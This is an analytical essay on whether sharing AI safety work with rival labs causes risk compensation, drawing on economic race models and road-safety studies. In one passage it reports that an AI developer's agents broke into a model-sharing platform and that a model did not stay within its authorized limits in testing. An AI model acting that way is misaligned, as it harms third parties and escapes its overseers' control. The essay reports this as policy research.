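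The lab's beliefs matter too. Suppose, in the version without a cap, that it thinks each unit of safety work is twice as effective as it is. With k = 1, it raises C from 3 to 7 when S rises from 2 to 4, and survival falls from 22 to 17 percent. Survival falls much further if the lab overestimates how quickly additional work helps. If it believes that safety work protects in proportion to S², the same rise in S leads it to raise C from 3 to 15, and survival falls from 22 percent to about 2.

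Trammell also points out that a lab needs time to respond, so the risk is lower than before from when the safety work arrives until the lab releases a more capable system. A provider that sees no change in the laggard's plans a month after sharing safety work has learned little about what the laggard will do next year.

### How competition absorbs small improvements

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the safety-performance tradeoff model to study several developers at once, and Modeling Cooperation turned it into a web app. Each developer picks a point on the tradeoff curve. Unlike Trammell's solitary lab, each one faces competition, which gives it a reason to take more risk.

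A simple model of a race shows how this can offset a safety improvement. Suppose two labs compete for a fixed prize, each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined capability, and neither gets anything after a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−(C₁ + C₂)/S), where C₁ and C₂ are the labs' capabilities and S is the level of safety. Each lab's best choice, given that the other does the same, is C = S/2. Neither lab can reach a capability above 1.

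| Safety work (S) | Each lab's capability | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 1 | 61% |
| 8 | 1 | 78% |

Increasing safety work from 1 to 2 units doesn't lower the risk, because both labs double their capability to keep up with each other. Neither gains from this, since each still has an even chance of the prize. Past 2 units, the labs have reached the limit on their capability, called the *performance boundary*, so further safety work lowers the risk.

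Modeling Cooperation also conclude from the full model that total safety may not rise until the cost of alignment has fallen far enough for companies to reach the boundary. A large improvement can get them there in one step, but competition may completely offset a small one.

Help does the most good when a firm is already pushing performance to its limit. Suppose both labs in the example are careless and believe safety work is twice as effective as it is. They choose the maximum capability of 1 even when S is 1, and have only a 14 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Raising S to 2 lifts that chance to 37 percent, because they can't raise capability any further. The same increase didn't improve the odds for the two better-informed labs. The careless labs were much more dangerous to begin with, but a provider shouldn't rule out helping a lagging lab because it ignores safety.

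Modeling Cooperation notes that its model leaves out safety improvements that raise the boundary by making researchers more likely to develop new technologies. It expects some risk compensation from such improvements, though probably less than among companies far below the boundary. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make new products possible.

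Modeling Cooperation treat a net increase in risk as an edge case that is "highly unlikely to apply in practice." It requires that the safety improvement work at all levels of performance and that the model use a particular mathematical form to decide who wins the race. The net increase in Trammell's model relies on a similar assumption, since doubling S in his formula allows twice as much capability at the same risk, however capable the system is. A provider can therefore check whether each piece of free safety work would still work on the more dangerous system that the lagging rival might build next. Tests and filters often need rebuilding for a new generation of models, which makes a net increase in risk less likely.

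### Hostile competitors

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyzes when competing states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile to each other, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the technology until it has caught up. If they are highly hostile and the state that is behind is close to the leader, it will cut corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. The shared risk then falls if it catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

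The same analysis finds that risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when competitors aren't yet deploying them. A state already deploying them despite the risk has less room to respond this way. Its hostility makes it more dangerous, but also makes it less likely to offset safety help by taking more risk.

Trammell's formula gives a rough idea of why. A lab that hates losing may prefer a catastrophe for everyone to a world in which it builds nothing and its rival wins, which would make k negative. With k = −0.5 and no cap, raising S from 2 to 4 lifts survival from 29 to 32 percent, whereas it cut survival from 61 to 47 percent when k was 1. This reading of k extends Trammell's model, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about states. A commercial lab that loses a race can usually still sell its products, so few labs should be as desperate as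 a state that fears military defeat.

Experiments with people support the idea that competitors take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind drove them towards the unsafe option. Earlier contest experiments, which the same paper reviews, found that people often take more risk when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the prize. The participants were individuals playing simplified games, whereas a lab's board has more time to think and more to lose.

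A lab's beliefs about its rival can have a similar effect. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes how an actor that overestimates a rival's capability may raise the risk by investing too much in its own capability. A provider's free safety tools could cause such an overestimate if the laggard takes them as a sign that the provider has a much stronger model it hasn't released.

### Gifts of computing power

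Mckay Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study cheaper computing power in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, where each lab buys it and divides it between performance and safety. Their formulas are:

- performance = B × (compute for performance)^β
- safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds against the lab causing a disaster. A and B are the lab's productivity in each kind of work, α and β describe how well each kind scales with compute, and θ is how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance rises.

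If a lab doubles its compute for both purposes, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the lab starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. If θ is 0.5, the doubling raises that chance to about 83 percent. If θ is 2, it lowers the chance to about 74 percent, even though the lab has doubled its safety effort. In the model, cheaper compute reduces safety for identical competitors whenever θ is greater than α/β.

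A very large subsidy to one lab can make a disaster as unlikely as the giver wishes, because the other labs can no longer compete and the winner has resources to spare for safety. This doesn't work if labs value performance for its own sake. A smaller subsidy may only make the race closer. In one of the paper's examples, one lab is twice as productive as the other at raising performance, and any subsidized lab pays half price for compute. When θ is high, subsidizing the more productive lab is safer than subsidizing the other lab or both, but subsidizing neither is safest.

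In the model, a subsidy does more good at a careful lab than at a careless one when only the winner can cause a disaster and the careless lab thinks safety takes almost no effort. If "careful" instead means that a lab would suffer more from a disaster, helping the less careful lab is often better. A subsidy to the careful lab pushes its rival to cut corners. Subsidizing the rival instead relieves that pressure, and the careful lab won't cut its own safety as far in response.

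Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager checked these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them. In their model, labs also can't leave the race. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices doesn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks a discount for labs that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

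### A fixed sacrifice or a fixed level of risk

All these models assume that a lab reconsiders how to balance safety against performance whenever the tradeoff between them changes. Some labs may follow a simpler rule. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, describes developers that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Within that limit, they choose the measures that add the most safety.

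Suppose a lab will accept a 10 percent slowdown. Monitoring its AI agents would slow it by 5 percent and checking their code by 8 percent, so it can't do both. A free tool that cuts the slowdown from monitoring to 2 percent lets it do both, and the whole gain goes into safety.

A lab that aims for a fixed level of *risk* does the reverse, using free safety work to release more capable models. Suppose it releases any model whose estimated chance of a serious accident is at most 1 percent. If another lab's safety work halves that chance, it can release models whose risk would otherwise have been as high as 2 percent. It can do this without shrinking its safety team or breaking its own rules. Published release criteria can therefore help an outsider predict how a laggard will respond, if the laggard follows them.

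Redwood Research expects the fixed-sacrifice model to work well when a developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs but is in a hurry. The model also suits a developer that concedes a certain amount to safety-minded employees who choose the measures themselves. It fits poorly when a developer wants to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the developer then adopts whatever impresses them. Such a lab may not use a free method that greatly reduces risk if nobody outside would notice.

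### Are labs holding anything back?

Risk compensation can occur only if a lab is already holding back out of caution. One commenter on Trammell's essay argued that labs were not showing "meaningful restraint" and might never do so, in which case safety work would help without leading them to take more risk. Trammell largely agreed that labs were not showing such restraint at the time, but thought this had a good chance of changing. A future system might offer enormous benefits and carry large risks, and a lab that hesitated to deploy it would be far below its cap.

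The commenter's view has some support. Trout concluded in 2025 that competing AI firms mostly appeared to be putting off dealing with catastrophic risks until they arose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that labs in the race between the US and China are minimizing the "alignment tax", the computing power and time that safety takes, citing the closure of safety teams at major labs as an example. But closing a team is better evidence that a lab spends little on safety than that it lacks restraint, because a lab with hardly any safety staff may still delay a product it can't control.

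Trammell gives a possible example of compensation in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes models more reliable, and this may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. He doesn't measure this effect.

AI labs paused some of their training in 2026, which weakened the claim that they hold nothing back. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic wrote in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported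 another OpenAI pause, which was to last until the company was confident that it had additional safeguards.

The shelved release is the clearest example. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI had a finished or nearly finished product and a commercial reason to sell it, but safety concerns kept it off the market, which in Trammell's terms means that C was below the cap.

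A free method for keeping agents within their authorized limits could therefore bring such a release forward. Whether this would be harmful risk compensation depends on how well the method works and what else the model can do. If the method removes the fault and the model has no other serious dangers, the public gets a better product with little extra risk. If the method only hides the fault from tests, or if the model is also much better at helping criminals, the lab will have released a dangerous model that it had been holding back.

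These pauses are weaker evidence about the size of the effect. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, and a lab that stops after a public break-in may be as worried about lawsuits and customers as about a catastrophe. The pauses also aren't evidence about labs that did not pause. The useful evidence about a particular laggard is a specific model, feature or training run that it has delayed for safety reasons and that the free safety work would make safer. If it has delayed nothing like that, the free work probably won't lead to much extra risk soon.

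The commenter also argued for sharing safety research because much of it helps labs agree on how large the risk is. If labs do start to hold back, the commenter expected the greatest danger to come from whichever lab most underestimates the risk. Trammell agreed that such research is less worrying, and he treats tests that reveal danger separately from work that makes a system safer. In his model, with k = 1, 2 units of safety work and no cap, a lab that thinks the work is twice as effective as it is chooses C = 3, and survival is 22 percent. If a test corrects its belief, the lab chooses C = 1, and survival rises to 61 percent. A tool such as Petri can raise survival in this way when it finds faults, but it can lower survival when a good score makes a lab overconfident.

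### Evidence from roads and racetracks

Researchers have studied risk compensation mainly among drivers, usually by comparing a safety measure's predicted benefit with its actual benefit. If engineers predict 10 percent fewer deaths and deaths fall by only 6 percent, changed behavior may have offset 40 percent of the predicted benefit. *Road safety policy*, a review of the theory, points out that safety models typically leave out such changes in behavior.

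The economist Sam Peltzman began the modern debate in 1975 with *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the safety devices that the law had begun to require in the 1960s. Peltzman used the pattern of deaths before those rules to estimate how many people would have died without them, and found that the rules had not reduced deaths. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed, which is consistent with protected drivers becoming less careful. His comparison between states did not show that shift from deaths inside cars to pedestrian deaths.

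*Risk compensation*, an encyclopedia article, reports that a later reanalysis of Peltzman's data found numerous errors, and that his model failed to predict death rates even before regulation. American motor vehicle deaths per person fell by more than half between 1966 and 2012, though better roads and medicine also contributed. The article concludes that compensation exists in many settings but generally offsets less than half of the direct benefit.

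Seat belt laws allow a cleaner test, because if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied belt use and traffic deaths in American states from 1983 to 1997. They found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others.

Many American states repealed or weakened their motorcycle helmet laws in the late 1970s, which let researchers test what happens when a safety measure is removed. If riders had fully compensated for helmets by taking more risks, deaths should have stayed about the same. Watson, Zador and Wilks (1980) compared these states with nearby states that had kept their laws, and found that deaths typically rose by almost 40 percent. Slate's *The Insidious Idea About "Safety" That Keeps Putting Us in Danger* argues that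 the risk compensation hypothesis usually gets ambiguous results, or fails, when researchers test it.

Antilock brakes are better evidence than seat belts that people turn extra safety into extra risk. A taxi company in Munich fitted them to part of its fleet, and researchers tracked the cars for three years. Among 747 accidents, taxis with the new brakes did no better than the others. Observers who rode along found that drivers with the new brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less well. Other research described in the encyclopedia article found that drivers with antilock brakes followed the car in front more closely. Unlike a seat belt, better brakes change how the car performs, and a driver notices the difference every day. AI safety work that makes a product visibly more reliable may resemble antilock brakes more than seat belts.

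Trammell considers the evidence from NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, especially strong. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found clear signs in records of individual races that drivers drove more recklessly when their cars were safer. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010) found that accidents became more frequent after NASCAR made head and neck restraints compulsory, following Dale Earnhardt's death in 2001. The extra accidents did not cancel the protection, as no driver died in a top-series race over the next two decades, though that period also brought softer barriers and stronger cars.

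Trammell explains the contrast by how much a driver gains from taking more risk. A commuter who drives recklessly saves a few minutes, but a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. He adds that studies can miss compensation that takes years to appear, and that drivers would surely be more careful if steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. The spike example shows that people respond to danger in principle, but it doesn't show how much of a typical safety improvement their response cancels. A possible delay is a reason to keep watching a laggard, but it isn't evidence that the effect exists.

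Like racing drivers, AI labs compete for position. But most of the people an AI accident could harm don't work at the lab, so a lab has less reason to be careful than a driver, whose own life is at stake. The road studies may therefore understate how much of a safety gain a laggard would offset. In the earlier example, a program halves a 2 percent yearly chance of a serious accident. If the laggard offset half of that reduction, the risk would be 1.5 percent. If it offset more, as a lab in a close race might, the risk would be between 1.5 and 2 percent, or above 2 percent if the program also made a much riskier product possible.

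## Checking whether rivals copy a more careful competitor

If labs take risks partly because their rivals do, one lab's care might make its rivals more careful. This could make up for some of the safety work that rivals skip because the lab shares its own for free. Several models and one experiment suggest that rivals do become more careful under certain conditions. But nearly all of them concern a competitor that slows down or spends more on its own safety, and a lab can publish a safety tool without doing either.

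### Why a threatened lab cuts safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this reasoning formally in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Polborn describes their setup in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). Several teams compete to be the first to build advanced AI, and a team that skimps on safety is more likely to win. The other teams stop once one succeeds, so only the winner's safety determines whether there is a catastrophe.

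A small example shows how a threat reduces safety in such a race. Suppose the laggard is 0.2 units of capability ahead of the provider. Each lab gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety, and its safety level is also its chance of avoiding a catastrophe if it wins. Each lab values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by the other lab at 0.5, and a catastrophe at 0.

1. If the laggard chooses safety level s, the provider can overtake it only by accepting a level below s − 0.2.
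2. Overtaking is therefore worth almost s − 0.2 to the provider, and letting the laggard win is worth 0.5 × s.
3. The provider prefers to overtake if s is above 0.4, so the laggard goes no higher than 0.4.

If the provider promises never to let its own safety fall below 0.3, and the laggard believes it, the provider can no longer overtake unless the laggard's safety exceeds 0.5. The laggard can raise its safety to 0.5 and still win, so the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 40 to 50 percent.

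*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the same problem without a formal model. Many AI companies would prefer less risk, but each fears losing ground if it alone invests in safety. Companies are more likely to be careful together if they trust one another, gain a lot when everyone is careful and lose a lot when nobody is. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being the only careless one.

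The argument holds only if coming first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies entering a market later often do better, partly because they can use the leader's research. A laggard that loses little by coming second faces little threat, so a slower provider wouldn't change the laggard's behavior much.

### When a commitment to caution spreads

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of coming first, which it values enormously, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

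In this model, a firm that credibly commits to safer, slower development leads its competitors to slow down too. All of them can end up better off, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A cautious government project could have a similar effect on private firms. The commitment has to be credible because competitors respond to what they expect the firm to do, and they have little reason to slow down if it could quietly speed up again.

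In Polborn's own 2025 model, the result is much less hopeful, because the careful lab copies the careless one. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Suppose the provider's technology has strength 1, the laggard's has strength 2, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of the total. The provider then wins one time in three. If it loosens its restrictions to match the laggard's, it wins half the time and adds no danger, because the laggard's restrictions were already that loose.

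In that model, all players end up with the same level of restrictions, and the player keenest to win determines which levels can last. If several levels can last, players who move in turn can settle on the safest one, so a lab that moves first might help the industry reach it. But it can't get the industry to accept tighter restrictions than the most reckless lab would tolerate.

Polborn worked on both models, which make different predictions because they start from different assumptions. A provider's caution is more likely to spread if it makes the laggard less afraid of losing and if the laggard can reduce the total danger by responding. It is less likely to spread if one reckless lab determines the danger for everyone and the lab with the strongest system wins almost the entire prize.

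Gan estimates how much rivals might slow down if one lab does. In the illustrative scenario, three racing labs each put half of their computing power into capability research. If one lab cuts that share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction from a common rule holding all three labs to the first lab's pace. If the first lab cuts its share to 10 percent instead, the others cut theirs only to 46 percent.

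Slight restraint by one lab can even make its rivals speed up. Gan finds that, with N labs, the rivals slow down instead only if the prize for leadership is more than N × (N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps anyway. That threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. A lab with several close competitors therefore shouldn't assume that they will match a modest slowdown.

### When a leader's pause lasts

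*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A shared safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

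Under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader holds back. Once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety does. So the leader must give up its lead before its rival shows any restraint.

Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarize that danger as a constant rate of disaster, the *effective hazard*, and compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. α is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

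| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing from every position |

In the middle range, the same pause can be a good or bad decision depending on how the rival responds. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader's capability is exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival is 0.1 units behind. The discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values later profits, is 3. The formulas then give the following values for the leader, per unit of its initial profit.

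| What the leader does | What the rival does after catching up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, then keeps pace with safety | Keeps pace with safety | 0.370 |
| Races from the start | Never catches up | 0.345 |
| Holds back, then races | Races | 0.340 |

Both firms prefer pacing to racing, but the leader won't hold back unless it expects its rival to do the same later. It also won't hold back if safety is very far behind, because the wait would be too long and existing systems would stay dangerous throughout.

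Pacing is harder when firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm can then race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is above the threshold, and the other values stay the same, pacing lasts only if the firms see each other's progress within about 0.6 units of time. In that time, a firm racing in secret builds a lead of about 0.3 units of capability over a rival that is still pacing. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay in seeing each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten this delay.

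The same logic applies to a less careful competitor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

### What people did in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is the most direct test of whether people match a competitor's care. The analysis covers 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, knowing the other's earlier choices. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. The choices also earned points each round.

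| Player's choice | Points if the rival chose safe | Points if the rival chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a 60 percent group, a winner who chose unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

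The data didn't support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The findings about competition come from later, exploratory analysis.

The rival's previous move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to about 65 percent. Players were more likely to choose safe after their rival did, even though a careful rival was easy to beat. Against someone who always chose safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds would win the 100 points, with less than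 a 7 percent chance of a setback when the maximum risk was 60 percent.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result only just reached statistical significance, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice fell slightly with each step behind.

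These are associations, because each player's moves depended on everything both players had done earlier. Also, the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt every lab.

The experiment's risk levels are a closer match for free safety work than the rival's moves are. Like a published safety method, a lower maximum risk would make unsafe development less dangerous without slowing the rival. Lowering it from 90 to 60 percent had no detectable effect on how often players chose unsafe development. The 10 percent group differed more, but from the second round on that difference wasn't statistically significant either. These results give little sign that free safety work would make rivals more or less careful, though a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

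### Slowing down and giving away a tool

A provider that publishes tools while racing at full speed leaves its rivals as threatened as before. In the earlier race between a laggard ahead by 0.2 and a provider close behind, suppose the provider releases a tool that adds 0.1 to both labs' safety at no loss of speed. The laggard becomes safer, but so does the provider, which can now overtake with less risk of a catastrophe. To stay ahead, the laggard cuts its own safety work from 0.4 to 0.3, so its total safety doesn't change.

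| What the provider does | Laggard's own safety | Safety from the tool | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 40% |
| Promises to keep its own safety at 0.3 or above | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Gives away a tool worth 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Gives away a tool worth 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Makes the promise and gives away the tool worth 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60% |

Under the promise in the last row, the tool doesn't count towards the provider's 0.3, so the provider can't use it to go faster and the tool adds its full value. A large tool helps even without the promise, because the provider has no safety left to cut to overtake. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a free tool helps more when the provider also commits to restraint.

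Gan's scenario supports the same conclusion. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive at every lab, racing labs raise the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 61 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 percent, but it would have fallen to 63 percent if they hadn't sped up. If every lab immediately published its *capability* findings, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Publishing safety findings doesn't remove the reward for being first. Real capability releases would fall short of Gan's ideal case, because labs publish late and keep some of their work private.

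Fudenberg and Koh offer the best reason to think that free safety work could still encourage restraint. In their model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is a constant 0.4. If safety progresses at a rate of g = 0.5, firms can't sustain pacing. If shared research raises g to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6. The hazard now lies between them, so both pacing and racing are possible, and pacing still requires the firms to expect restraint from each other.

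A single tool is unlikely to raise g, the lasting speed of safety progress. It raises the safety threshold once, which could persuade a leader to pause if safety had been slightly too far behind. A steady program of shared research is more likely to raise g. Paying for outside evaluators may also help, because they can show each lab what the other is building and make secret racing harder.

A gift may also free part of the laggard's budget. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With only a few firms competing, the extra resources may also make development safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above a critical number of firms, they make development more dangerous. This result is only a rough guide to a gift that mainly helps one laggard, because it concerns resources given to all firms.

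The timing of releases adds a further difficulty. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now or test it for another period. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market, while waiting lets a firm learn from its rival's experience. If a firm would learn more from its own tests than from watching its rival, an early release by the rival makes the firm want to release early too, for fear of missing out. A lab can remove that pressure on its rival by holding back its own system, but not by publishing tests alone.

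Shared safety methods could even increase the pressure to release early. Labs that rely on the same method may share its faults, which would make their systems more likely to be safe or unsafe together. In Choi and colleagues' model, this correlation makes a rush to release more likely. A firm with a safe system gains more from a head start if its rival's system is probably safe too, since an unsafe rival would have to leave the market anyway. Better testing can make a rush either more or less likely in the model.

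Askell and colleagues recommend joint work on research and engineering problems to improve cooperation. Sharing safety work for free may build trust, and a lab that shares work it needed anyway loses little if nobody reciprocates. But sharing doesn't reduce what a rival gains by being the only careless lab. A rival that copies this example exactly might publish a tool of its own and keep racing.

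### Safety as a selling point

Rivals may also copy a careful lab because they want its customers. If buyers prefer safer systems and can recognize them, a lab with better safety takes business from the others until they improve. A lab that gives its safety work away may lose that advantage.

Suppose a provider's filter wins it contracts worth 30 that would otherwise go to the laggard. The laggard could build an equally good filter for 20, so it has a reason to do so. If the provider gives its filter away, the laggard can win back the contracts without spending the 20. Its system is no less safe than if it had built the filter itself, but its safety staff haven't gained the experience of building one.

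What the laggard does next depends on whether buyers can tell when one system is safer than another. If they only check that a lab has a filter, further safety work won't win the laggard any contracts. But a free test can create competition on safety. Suppose buyers can't tell that the laggard's model is worse until a public test shows it, and the laggard then stands to lose the same contracts worth 30. It would gain by spending 20 to fix the faults. This works only if buyers see comparable scores from someone they trust, because a laggard that runs the test privately can keep a bad result to itself.

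So giving away a finished safeguard tends to weaken a rival's commercial reason to invest in safety, while a free and trusted way to compare systems tends to strengthen it. The size of both effects depends on how much buyers know and care about safety. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't evaluate aviation software themselves and will have similar trouble with complex AI models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that customers may put features and performance ahead of safety. It contrasts AI with medicines, where regulators require extensive testing before sale and both doctors and patients strongly prefer products proven safe.

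Large corporate customers can run their own tests, so they may favor a lab whose model leaks less private data or follows instructions more reliably. They have less reason to pay for protection against harm to everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harm is spread widely, comes late or is hard to trace. A lab that gives away a filter for embarrassing answers may therefore stop labs from competing for customers on that feature. Giving away a method for preventing a catastrophe is less likely to have this effect, because few customers would have chosen a lab for that reason.

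## Checking whether help weakens the pressure on a rival to act

Customers are only one source of pressure on a lagging lab. It may also do safety work because it fears the harm its neglect would cause, or because staff, investors and regulators would object if it did none. The lab will be less afraid if it expects somebody else to prevent the harm, and it will face weaker objections if outsiders give it credit for work it didn't do.

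### The Samaritan's dilemma

In a 1975 essay, the economist James Buchanan described what he called the *Samaritan's dilemma*. A kind person would rather help someone in need than watch them suffer. The person in need knows this, and so has less reason to make an effort. The helper could change that by sometimes refusing, but refusing also hurts the helper, and it is harder the more they care. According to ProMarket, an economics publication, much of the essay concerned "strategic courage", the willingness to accept that hurt.

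A provider that shares the danger is in the same position even if it doesn't care about the laggard. Suppose each lab will lose 10 if nobody fills a gap in the laggard's safety. The laggard can fill it for 4, while the provider would need 6 because it knows the laggard's systems less well.

| What happens | Laggard's loss | Provider's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The laggard fills the gap | 4 | 0 |
| The provider fills the gap | 0 | 6 |
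| Nobody fills the gap | 10 | 10 |

If the laggard does nothing, the provider fills the gap, because it prefers losing 6 to losing 10. The laggard can predict this, so it waits. The provider then fills the gap at a loss of 6 instead of 4, and the laggard, which is responsible for the gap, loses nothing.

The provider could threaten not to fill the gap. If the laggard believed the threat, it would give up 4 to avoid losing 10. But once the laggard has waited, the provider still does better by filling the gap, so the laggard has little reason to believe the threat.

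The laggard may still be unsure whether it will be rescued. If it puts the chance of rescue at p, its expected loss from waiting is (1 − p) × 10. It invests only if that loss is more than 4, which means p must be below 0.6. It would invest at a 50 percent chance of rescue, where the expected loss is 5, but not at 70 percent, where it is 3.

The cutoff depends heavily on how much of the harm would fall on the laggard itself.

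| Laggard's loss if the gap stays open | It fills the gap if it puts the chance of rescue below |
|---|---|
| 3 | It never fills the gap |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 40 | 90% |

A laggard that would lose 40 from the gap will wait only if it is almost certain of rescue. One that would lose only 3 won't spend 4 to fill the gap even if it expects no help, so rescuing it doesn't displace any work of its own. The dilemma is worst for a laggard that would lose slightly more from the gap than it would spend to fill it.

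A provider that expects many such gaps might refuse to fill one in order to change what the laggard does later. Refusing leaves it 4 worse off than filling the gap would, and it is 6 better off each time the laggard then fills a later gap itself. A refusal with a one-in-three chance of working is therefore worthwhile if more than two later gaps are at stake. This reasoning applies to dangers such as a leak of customer data or an embarrassing chatbot. The threat to refuse is least believable when the danger is a catastrophe that would end both companies, because there would be no later gaps.

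### Acting first and leaving the cost to others

A laggard can also leave the work to the provider by deciding first how much to contribute. In 1994 the economist Hal Varian studied two parties who contribute to a public good one after the other. Their total contribution is never higher than when they decide at the same time, and it can be lower, because the first can give little and leave the second to make up most of the difference.

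In the earlier example, the two labs have 90 each to spend, and each contributes 10 if they decide at the same time. If the laggard decides first, the provider will contribute 0.8 units less for every unit the laggard contributes, so each unit the laggard spends adds only 0.2 to the total. Under the standard formula for preferences like these, the laggard contributes nothing. The provider then contributes 18, a fifth of its 90, and the laggard has 90 left for its product instead of 80.

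The provider could gain the same advantage by going first and contributing nothing, and then the laggard would pay the 18. Whoever goes first must make a decision that it can't easily reverse. Leaving safety jobs vacant doesn't qualify, because the laggard could fill them next month. Releasing a model without a filter is harder to reverse, because people are already using the model by the time the provider decides how to respond.

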